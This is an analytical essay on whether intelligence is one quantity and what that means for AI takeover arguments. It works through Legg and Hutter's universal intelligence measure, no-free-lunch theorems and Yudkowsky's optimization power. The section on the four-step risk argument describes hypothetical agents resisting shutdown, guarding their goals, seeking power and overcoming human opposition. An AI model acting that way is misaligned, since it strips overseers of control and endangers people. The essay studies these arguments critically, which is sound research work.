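# Intelligence as the Power to Steer Outcomes Across Domains in AI Risk Arguments

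## The objection that intelligence is not one quantity, and the risk argument it targets

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe usually begin with machines that become more intelligent than people. The feared result is a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Critics have long objected that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, such as memory, planning and social judgement, so "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning. If they are right, and if the risk arguments depend on that phrase, the arguments fail regardless of what the machines would do.

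The technology writer Kevin Kelly stated the objection in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He aimed it at the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a graph of intelligence as a single line. On such a line, small animals are at the low end and geniuses are much further up. Kelly compares this to measuring sound in decibels. Anyone who thinks of intelligence as loudness can easily imagine turning it up far beyond the human level.

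He denies that intelligence is a scalar, a single number that ranks everything measured from less to more. Temperature is a scalar, but weather isn't, because one day can be warmer and another wetter, and there is no fact about which day has more weather.

Kelly's evidence comes largely from animals. Zoologists have no measure that would let them rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a horse from least to most intelligent, as they should if intelligence were a single quantity. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can, though most of its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Similarly, a calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic and a search engine outdoes everyone at recall, but nobody calls either one superhuman, because people do so many other things better. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

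The essay also makes a forecast, which is easy to confuse with its claim about meaning. Kelly accepts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with the industrial revolution. After two centuries, machines as a class outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. Kelly bases the forecast on an engineering maxim that designers have to make trade-offs because they cannot optimise every dimension at once. The forecast could be false even if intelligence has many dimensions, because one system might come to lead in all of them.

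Kelly's remaining points are that imitating human thought in silicon is costly, that every dimension of intelligence is finite, and that experiments on cells or particles take time however clever the experimenter is. He ends by granting that he could be wrong and supporting efforts to build friendly AI.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the idea of trade-offs further in an essay of the same year, now on The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel draws on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that an algorithm that performs better on one class of problems must perform worse on another. The theorems cover all possible problems, regardless of how likely anyone is to encounter them. Hoel acknowledges this and relies instead on a looser principle, which he supports with an analogy from evolution. He argues that one can define an organism fitter than every existing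 species in every environment, hardier than a tardigrade and a better hunter than a pack of orcas, but that no such organism could exist. He thinks the same is true of a mind that far outperforms humans at everything.

One reader replied to Hoel that the theorems do not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. This is a good reply, because a system that isn't best at everything could still be much better than people at a great many things, and Hoel gives no reason to think that humans are already near the limit. Hoel later added that single systems now do well across many tasks and that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still considers superintelligence impossible.

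Philosophers still raise this objection. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a draft on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's website, discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's account of "narrow AI", systems that perform one useful function at human level or better. On a linear scale of intelligence, these systems rank below people because they do so few things, even though some of them outperform every person at their one function. Such a scale combines how well a system performs with how many things it can do, and someone has to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

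### Suitcase words

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, supplied the term "suitcase word", which critics often use to express this doubt. A suitcase word covers many different things, but people use it as if it meant only one. In *Falling in Love*, a 2005 draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky gives the example of "love", which covers a parent's attachment to a child, a patriot's allegiance to a country and a mathematician's devotion to proofs. In a 1998 interview, *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, he guessed that "consciousness" covers perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms. He thought the single name does harm because it leads people to treat these mechanisms as one thing with no structure to analyse.

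Another 2005 draft chapter, *Consciousness*, shows how to unpack such a word. In its example, Joan is crossing a street to deliver a report when she hears a car, hesitates and sprints across. She later reflects that her injured knee might have failed. Minsky lists 27 things she did, rather than asking how conscious she was. They include recognising a sound, imagining two futures, choosing between them, recalling the knee and picturing what her friends would have thought. He expects each to need its own explanation. He adds that most everyday words about minds work this way, and gives "intelligence" as one of two examples.

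If Minsky is right that the word "intelligence" covers dozens of unlike processes, Kelly's doubt that it is a single quantity gains some support, because it isn't obvious what that quantity would measure. But Minsky was describing what goes on inside a mind, and his view doesn't imply a limit on what machines can do. He believed that in principle they could do everything a conscious human being can do.

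In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the word "intelligence" covers both a machine's performance at one task and the general competence a person would bring to it. He argues that people see the performance and infer the competence, and concludes that fears of runaway AI are not "even remotely well grounded".

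Brooks (2017) illustrated the error with a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can describe the photograph can also estimate how far someone can throw a Frisbee and say whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling systems of the time could only produce the caption. Language models now answer such questions easily, so the example no longer describes the best systems, but the warning still applies to any machine whose abilities do not come in the combinations found in people. To conclude that machines are safe, however, Brooks needs a further premise, that they will continue to lack the abilities that would make them dangerous, and the ambiguity of the word "intelligence" does not establish that.

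### The risk argument in four steps

The risk argument concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions in an environment in pursuit of some goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents as systems with goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, which do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A language model alone fits this description poorly. It fits better once a user supplies an objective, the model drafts a plan, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

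In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a pizza example to show that an agent's skill is different from its goal, the outcome its choices aim at. Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite taste. A pineapple pizza could mean that Alice chose badly or that Bob chose well, so nobody can judge either one's competence without knowing what each wanted.

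A domain is a class of problems or settings with its own causal regularities. Chess is one example. The program Stockfish steers chess games to checkmate better than any human player, but it cannot influence the weather, the stock market or a person who tries to switch it off.

With these terms the classical argument runs as follows.

1. Developers build capable AI agents, able to reach goals in many domains.
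2. Some of these agents have goals that differ from ours. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an agent's ability gives no assurance about its aims.
3. Agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources, and so tend to pursue them. This claim is called instrumental convergence.
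4. Some of the agents can overcome human resistance, and their pursuit of these means ends in takeover.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the second and third steps their standard form. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to a final one. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out wisdom and moral insight. Under that definition, a very intelligent agent could aim only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, because skill at finding means is useful for any goal.

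Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving an agent any chosen goal is easy. It also does not show that bad goals are likely, so the argument needs another premise, which Tarsney calls alignment difficulty. This is the claim that it is hard to train an agent to have the intended values, or at least hard to be confident of success before the agent is deployed. Tarsney is unsure whether this will prove true.

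Survival is the simplest case of instrumental convergence. An agent whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it does not value its own existence. It has a similar reason to protect its final goal. If an agent that maximises paperclips comes to want fewer of them, the world will probably contain fewer paperclips, which is a loss judged by its current goal. Information, resources and open options help with nearly any project, and many writers call all of these power.

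Bostrom's formulation of instrumental convergence combines two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may likewise decline to pursue something that would help it achieve one of them. The argument for an AI takeover needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it.

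The fourth step compares the agent with people. Tarsney distinguishes several ways a superhuman agent's pursuit of power could be catastrophic. The loss of human control might itself be the catastrophe. The agent might use its power to achieve a final goal incompatible with human survival, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or its best route to power might involve killing or enslaving people so they could not threaten it later. Each presupposes that the agent overcomes opposition, and Bostrom has elsewhere listed the strategic abilities this might require.

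Other versions cut the argument more finely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's, as Thorstad presents it, has six premises about the years up to 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI systems.
- There are strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways.
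- The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered.
- That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's opening premise describes the systems as powerful and agentic, and none of the six places minds on a scale of intelligence.

### The reply, and three separate questions

Defenders answer that the argument needs only a system that can achieve its goals in many domains, whatever mix of abilities it uses. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, Yudkowsky and Soares see no need to assign exact levels of intelligence to ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies. They hold that it is enough for AI systems to eventually surpass people at skills of immense practical importance.

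Whether this reply works depends on three questions that people in the dispute tend to conflate. The first is whether the risk argument assumes that intelligence is a single number. Bostrom's wording gives Kelly some evidence that it does. *The Superintelligent Will* presents intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, and the orthogonality thesis refers to a "level of intelligence". Yet the same paper allows that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain", which would be odd if intelligence were a single number, so the axis may be a convenient illustration rather than a premise.

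It is also unclear whether instrumental convergence requires intelligence to be a single quantity. Whether a means serves a goal seems to depend on how the world works, but an agent also has to notice the connection and act on it, and Bostrom holds that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice. If intelligence has several components, anyone making this argument has to specify which one enables an agent to notice. For example, a system might design new molecules better than any chemist but never work out that its project would go better if nobody switched it off.

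The question is harder for takeover, because there the agent has opponents. Even a weak agent can have reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, but whether it could defeat people who are trying to stop it depends on how its abilities compare with theirs. The comparison might have to cover nearly everything people can do, or only a few abilities such as persuasion and breaking into computers. Lacking one ability might also be enough to make the attempt fail, even if the agent was far ahead in the rest.

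## Legg and Hutter's definition: success averaged over many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gave a mathematical version of the idea that a system counts as intelligent if it reaches its goals in many domains. They wanted one measure that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had earlier developed the theory of an ideal learning agent from which the measure derives. An IQ score would not work because it rates a person relative to a group of other people, and some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others.

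After surveying definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter settled on an informal one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is whatever the agent acts on and receives signals from, such as a board game, a maze or the physical world.

This definition lists no abilities. Legg and Hutter discuss a statement by 52 experts that describes intelligence as reasoning, planning, learning quickly and so on. They agree that an agent without one of these capacities would cope with fewer environments, but they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities and allow that a machine might succeed through others that people lack. The definition is therefore compatible with Minsky's view that "intelligence" covers many different processes, since it refers only to what those processes achieve together.

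### From agent to formula

In the formal version, an agent repeatedly sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward. The reward is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because they can convey a goal without language, as when a trainer gives a dog treats.

Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether the coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

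The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that sets the probability of each action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, $\mu$, is a similar rule for observations and rewards. Neither rule refers to internal workings, so $\pi$ could describe a program or a person pressing buttons.

The next step is to score one agent in one environment, and the score depends on how long the agent has to prove itself. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which means that each environment already settles how much early and late rewards count. The agent's value in an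 environment is then its expected total reward:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward in the first round, $r_2$ the reward in the second and so on, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all the ways the interaction might go, weighted by their probability.

Measuring intelligence requires more than one environment. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Legg and Hutter therefore include every environment that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight in an average.

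Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. A person taking an intelligence test is expected to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$, but its next value is 58, which no examiner would accept. They want their measure to favour agents that expect simple patterns, so they give simple environments more weight.

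Simplicity needs a definition too. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine, which is a universal computer able to run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A random string of that length almost certainly has no short program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which makes the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Multiplying the agent's value in each environment by that environment's weight, and adding up the results, gives its universal intelligence:

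$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

A complex environment can still be easy. If an elaborate environment gives full reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing will get full reward. The weights depend on the length of the environment's description, not on how hard it is to succeed there.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess, where it does well, has a small weight, and it gets little reward anywhere else. *Universal Intelligence* ranks it below a very basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. Such a program gets some reward in almost any environment that contains a pattern. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, favours the simple ones, and picks the action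 with the greatest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate $K$ exactly, so nobody can work out an agent's true score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter had anticipated this complaint and compared their measure with the mathematical definition of randomness, which is useful even though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random.

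### A single number and its weights

People who defend the risk argument against Kelly often cite this definition, but it makes intelligence a scalar, and Kelly said no such measure existed. Legg and Hutter count it as an advantage that their measure gives a real number, which lets anyone compare agents "on a single scale".

That does not refute Kelly, because anyone can combine several quantities into one by assigning weights. A meteorologist could define a weather score that combines temperature and rainfall, but would have to decide how many degrees a millimetre of rain is worth. The resulting score can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and two agents, P and Q.

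| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity $K$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Weight $2^{-K}$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Value for agent P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| Value for agent Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.475 |

P is the more intelligent agent by this measure. Reversing the complexities, so that environment 1 has 3 bits and environment 3 has 1, lowers P's total to 0.2625 and raises Q's to 0.5125, although neither agent has changed. P beats Q by 0.4 in environment 1 and loses by 0.4 in each of the others, so P scores higher only if environment 1 has more weight than the other two combined.

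A different reference machine could cause such a reversal. The length of a program depends on the language, and a language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in very few bits. This effect is limited because any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so a change of machine lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and in the example two bits were enough to change the order. Legg and Hutter conceded that the ranking of agents could depend on the machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

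Eight years later, Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed how large the effect can be. They take any strategy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, and describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that strategy but gives zero reward forever once it departs from it. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it outweighs nearly everything else, so an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

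They can also give AIXI a very low score. In another environment, the first action AIXI would take leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

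Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural. The proofs do not show that an ordinary choice of machine would put Deep Blue above a broad learner, and Legg and Hutter found that natural choices made little difference to the order of their simple examples. But nobody has been able to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal was to rate universal machines by how easily they could simulate one another, but this yielded no stable ratings. Another is to require a short translator between the chosen machine and a trusted one, but then someone has to choose the trusted one. Two people could therefore use different reasonable machines, disagree about whether P or Q is more intelligent, and both be right by their own scale. One agent ranks above another under all weights only if it dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Leike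 and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments.

Some critics also reject the principle behind the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight.

### No free lunch: the case of equal weights

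The no-free-lunch theorems, which Hoel used against superintelligence, apply when every possible problem counts equally. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) explains them for search problems, in which a method looks for the highest value of an unknown function by trying one point at a time. Averaged over all possible functions, no method does better than trying new points at random, so a method that always moves uphill finds the peak no sooner on average than one that always moves downhill.

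Prediction works the same way. Three coin flips have eight possible sequences. After any first two flips, one sequence continues with heads and another with tails, so if all eight count equally, every rule for predicting the third flip is right half the time. Longer sequences do not help, because even after a thousand heads in a row, one sequence continues with heads and another with tails.

Everitt and colleagues report that the theorems hold exactly when any two functions that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely, so the weights need not all be equal. On a map of heights, for example, a mountain range would have to be as likely as the same heights scattered at random, which is obviously not true of real landscapes. Nearly all possible functions are patternless, so an equal average over them is mostly an average over noise.

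Legg and Hutter answered this objection in their original paper. The theorems do not apply to their measure because it does not weight environments equally. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of equal weights "misguided" for any real situation. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning wherever the data are simple.

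Everitt and colleagues prove that some search methods beat others once simple functions count more, but the advantage is small. Under weak assumptions, no computable method finds a function's maximum much faster, on average, than random search. A function that is flat except for a single peak, for example, has a short description but no slope to follow. Giving up equal weights therefore removes a proof that general ability is impossible, but it doesn't show that general ability is easy to achieve.

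### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's coin

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, used the theorems in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He was disputing the prediction that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design better AIs and soon far surpass human intelligence. He wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that the no-free-lunch theorem establishes this as a fact. He argued that we can understand a problem-solving method only in relation to a specific problem. He considered humans specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

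In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky compares four ways of predicting a series of coin flips, from the least general to the most.

The first always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is perfect for a coin with that bias but cannot adapt to any other.

The second is Laplace's rule of succession. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

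$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

The rule starts by giving heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. If the coin's true bias is 0.73, the rule's estimate gets close to 0.75 within a dozen flips and close to 0.73 after a couple of hundred, so it ends up predicting almost as well as the predictor that had 0.73 built in. If the true bias is 0.07, the estimate approaches 0.07 instead.

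A person is even more general. If a coin keeps repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule converges on a one-third chance of heads for every flip, while a person sees the pattern and soon predicts each flip with near certainty.

Solomonoff induction is at the top. It gives every computable sequence a starting probability based on the length of the program that generates it, much as universal intelligence weights environments. It can learn any pattern that a compact program produces, but it requires more computation than any physical computer could perform.

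Yudkowsky grants that none of these methods can beat a 50% guess if all sequences are equally likely. But someone who believed that would still give tails a 50% chance after seeing a thousand heads, whereas in our world past experience is a guide to the future. He adds that this is also true on the Moon, so people can function there even though evolution never prepared them for it. An octopus could not get there, which he takes as a sign that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do.

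This convincingly answers Chollet's use of the theorem. A system can be more general than another without doing better than chance on patternless problems, which nobody needs to solve. But this does not show that all minds can be ranked in a single order. Yudkowsky calls his ranking informal and claims it only for large differences. It works because each predictor does nearly as well as the one below it, even on the problems that best suit the lower one. P and Q do not fit this pattern because each is far better than the other in some environments. The four predictors also all perform the same task, and being better at prediction does not guarantee being better at, say, negotiation.

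Chollet's observation that the intelligent systems known in 2017 were highly specialised does not depend on the theorem, and evidence can settle it. Yudkowsky replies that people who use their whole intelligence can learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, although neither existed when human brains evolved. He expects they would also learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, even if the part of the brain that controls movement could not adapt to an octopus's body.

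### LeCun and Hassabis on "general" and "universal"

Two leading AI researchers had the same disagreement in December 2025. One was Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and who discussed the subject on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) reports his view that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. In a longer quotation in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he says people fail to notice this because they consider only the problems they can imagine, which they can handle. He also gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

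Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted, citing no free lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, Alan Turing's idealised computers with unlimited memory. He found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

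LeCun and Hassabis were largely talking about different things. LeCun was describing what brains can do with the memory and time they have, and Hassabis was describing what they could learn without those limits, so both could be right. But Hassabis's sense of "general" is too weak to be of much use in a risk argument, because an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable. Time limits matter in a risk argument because an AI system in conflict with people would have to learn what it needed before they stopped it.

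LeCun's position is also less reassuring about machines than it might seem, because if human abilities really are narrow, machines have less to surpass. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports that he dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" but believes human-level machine intelligence is possible. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes him as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Kelly predicted that no single machine would do this. LeCun's disagreement with people who fear takeover is about motives, since he considers intelligence and the desire to dominate separate.

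### The proposal to replace AGI

LeCun and three co-authors soon turned his objection into a proposal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that researchers should give up artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal. Many definitions of AGI describe a machine that can do everything people can. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this inconsistent, because human abilities cover only a sliver of possible tasks. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention keep it within that sliver. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better.

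They reject Legg and Hutter's definition for a different reason, that it is not feasible. They argue that a system with finite energy that tried to master infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each one, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorem in support.

This objection is based on a misreading of the formula. It assumes that the system divides its effort evenly across environments, but universal intelligence gives some environments more weight than others, so an agent can score well by concentrating on those with the most weight. The formula also only measures performance across environments and doesn't require any agent to do well in all of them. The objection does apply to someone who treats strong performance in every computable environment as an engineering target.

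Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to do best, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. Where a job needs several abilities, engineers could combine specialised systems.

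The proposal still has the problem of weights. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say that their argument does not depend on its definition. But if one system learned languages quickly and physical skills slowly, and another did the opposite, someone would have to decide how much each kind of skill counts to say which system adapts faster overall, as with P and Q.

It would also do little to weaken the risk argument. A system that can learn to outperform people at any human task can learn to outperform them at persuasion, military planning and breaking into computers. Dividing the work among specialists would help if each remained a tool with no wider objective, like a program that only predicts protein structures, but much less if something coordinated them in pursuit of a goal. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply to Chollet that it matters little whether there is one agent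 or a hundred if the whole behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way.

### Breadth of success without a neutral ranking

The first step of the risk argument refers to agents that can reach goals in many domains, and Legg and Hutter show that this phrase can be defined precisely. Under their definition, an agent's intelligence depends on its results, whatever abilities produce them. Like the orthogonality thesis, the definition doesn't tie intelligence to a particular goal, since an environment can reward anything.

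The argument doesn't need success in every possible environment. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum essay, notes that theorems about all environments are uninteresting because success in most of them would be enough. It then raises the question of whether some stronger result might show that broad ability is very hard to produce. In 2007 Legg and Hutter thought a limit of this kind for computable agents was conceivable but knew of none. Such a limit would affect the first step of the argument much more than the existing theorems do.

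A high score does not by itself make an agent dangerous, and people might not score especially well. Legg and Hutter note that much of the brain processes information from the human senses, and suggest that some learning algorithms might compare well with people across all computable environments. An algorithm could have more universal intelligence than any human and still be unable to stop a person from unplugging it.

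The weights make this worse. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the rest. At 100 bits, the weight is already less than one part in a million trillion trillion. Describing a stock exchange or a parliament would presumably take far more than 100 bits, so two agents could differ enormously in their ability to influence either one and still have nearly the same score.

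A measure of whether an AI system could overpower people has to give most of the weight to the environments where a struggle would take place, such as computer networks, markets and negotiations, all against human opponents. Those weights depend on a theory of how a takeover would happen, so people with different theories will rank the same systems differently.

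## Yudkowsky's definition: how far an agent steers outcomes

Legg and Hutter average an agent's success over many environments. Yudkowsky starts with a single outcome an agent has brought about and asks how unlikely an outcome at least that good would have been without the agent. He calls this improbability optimization power. It is only one part of intelligence, which he defines as efficient cross-domain optimization.

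### Optimization power in bits

The calculation in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and a way to count those outcomes. One takes the outcome $x$ that the agent achieved, counts every outcome the agent would like at least as much, and divides by the total. A smaller share means that the agent hit a smaller target. Minus the logarithm to base 2 turns this share into bits:

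$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

Suppose a panel has ten switches, each of which controls a lamp, and an agent wants as many lamps on as possible. The switches have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible settings. If the agent turns on all ten lamps, only one setting in 1,024 is as good, so its optimization power is 10 bits. If it turns on nine, 11 settings are at least as good, and its optimization power is about 6.5 bits. If it turns on five, which is the average result of setting the switches at random, 638 settings are at least as good, and its optimization power is only about 0.7 bits.

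Each additional bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million. Bits from independent tasks add up, so an agent that fully lights two such panels exerts 20 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because real targets can be extremely small. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008) gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, with roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle. The Corolla isn't optimal, since some arrangements would be faster or safer, but nailing boards together at random wouldn't produce even a wooden wagon.

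Yudkowsky accepts that no one can calculate exact figures for most real problems. He treats the formula as an ideal that practical measures can approximate.

### Which outcomes to count

The figure for the panel depends on how the outcomes are counted. Grouped by the number of lamps that are on, there are 11 outcomes, from none to ten, and lighting all ten scores 3.5 bits. If the only two outcomes are "fully lit" and "not fully lit", it scores 1 bit, even though the agent flips the same switches. The figure also depends on the size of the outcome space. An agent that has to print a whole number, and prefers small ones, will print zero. It scores about 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and 66 if it has room for twenty.

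Yudkowsky's answer is to weight each outcome by how probable it would be if nothing were optimizing. If the switches are set at random, a fully lit panel has a probability of 1 in 1,024 however anyone groups the settings. This works for switches, but it is often unclear what would have happened without the agent. A comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a forum post that tests several such formulas, gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport. The visitor can't predict the turns but is confident of arriving. To score the friend, the visitor has to imagine a driver who turns at random, which means forgetting that the friend is competent while keeping all other beliefs about the city. This is easy enough for one car journey, but it would be much harder for a company or an AI system that had influenced its surroundings for years.

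Even with an agreed baseline, a high score doesn't necessarily indicate a capable mind. Shane Legg objected in the comments on *Optimization* that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to hit if a smooth slope leads to it, while a larger target can be practically impossible to find if the space has no helpful structure. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. If all the digits must be the same, only two outputs succeed, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. If the output must be a pleasant song in a digital audio format, far more outputs succeed, so the score is lower, although the song is much harder to produce.

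Yudkowsky replied that people find the repeated digit easy because they see a short program that produces it. A mind that could only try random outputs would find it harder to produce than the song. He distinguished the optimization power a process exerts from the effort a particular mind needs to start it. Deep Blue exerted optimization power in every game, even when its programmers only had to press a button. The distinction is consistent, but it means that a few lines of code can score higher than a composer.

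The opposite error is more serious for an argument about risk. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. Half the outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can exert only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a structure around the sun to power endless checks that the coin is gone. The number of bits depends on how demanding the goal is, but an agent may do enormous things to make sure it achieves even a modest goal.

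The formula also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* illustrates this with three equally likely outcomes that are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. One action guarantees the outcome worth 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores about 0.58 bits. A second action has an even chance of producing the best outcome, which scores 1.58 bits, or the worst, which scores 0, for an average of 0.79. The second action therefore scores higher, although its average value to the agent is only 2.

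Stuart Armstrong had made a related complaint in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). He wrote that if an AI finds a solution that takes ten thousand more bits to locate than the human one but is only slightly better, the AI is "not one to fear". Researchers have since tried to repair the formula. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews the proposals without arriving at a satisfactory one, and the later *Optimisation Measures* shows that any measure that meets six natural-looking conditions is just a rescaled version of the agent's expected success.

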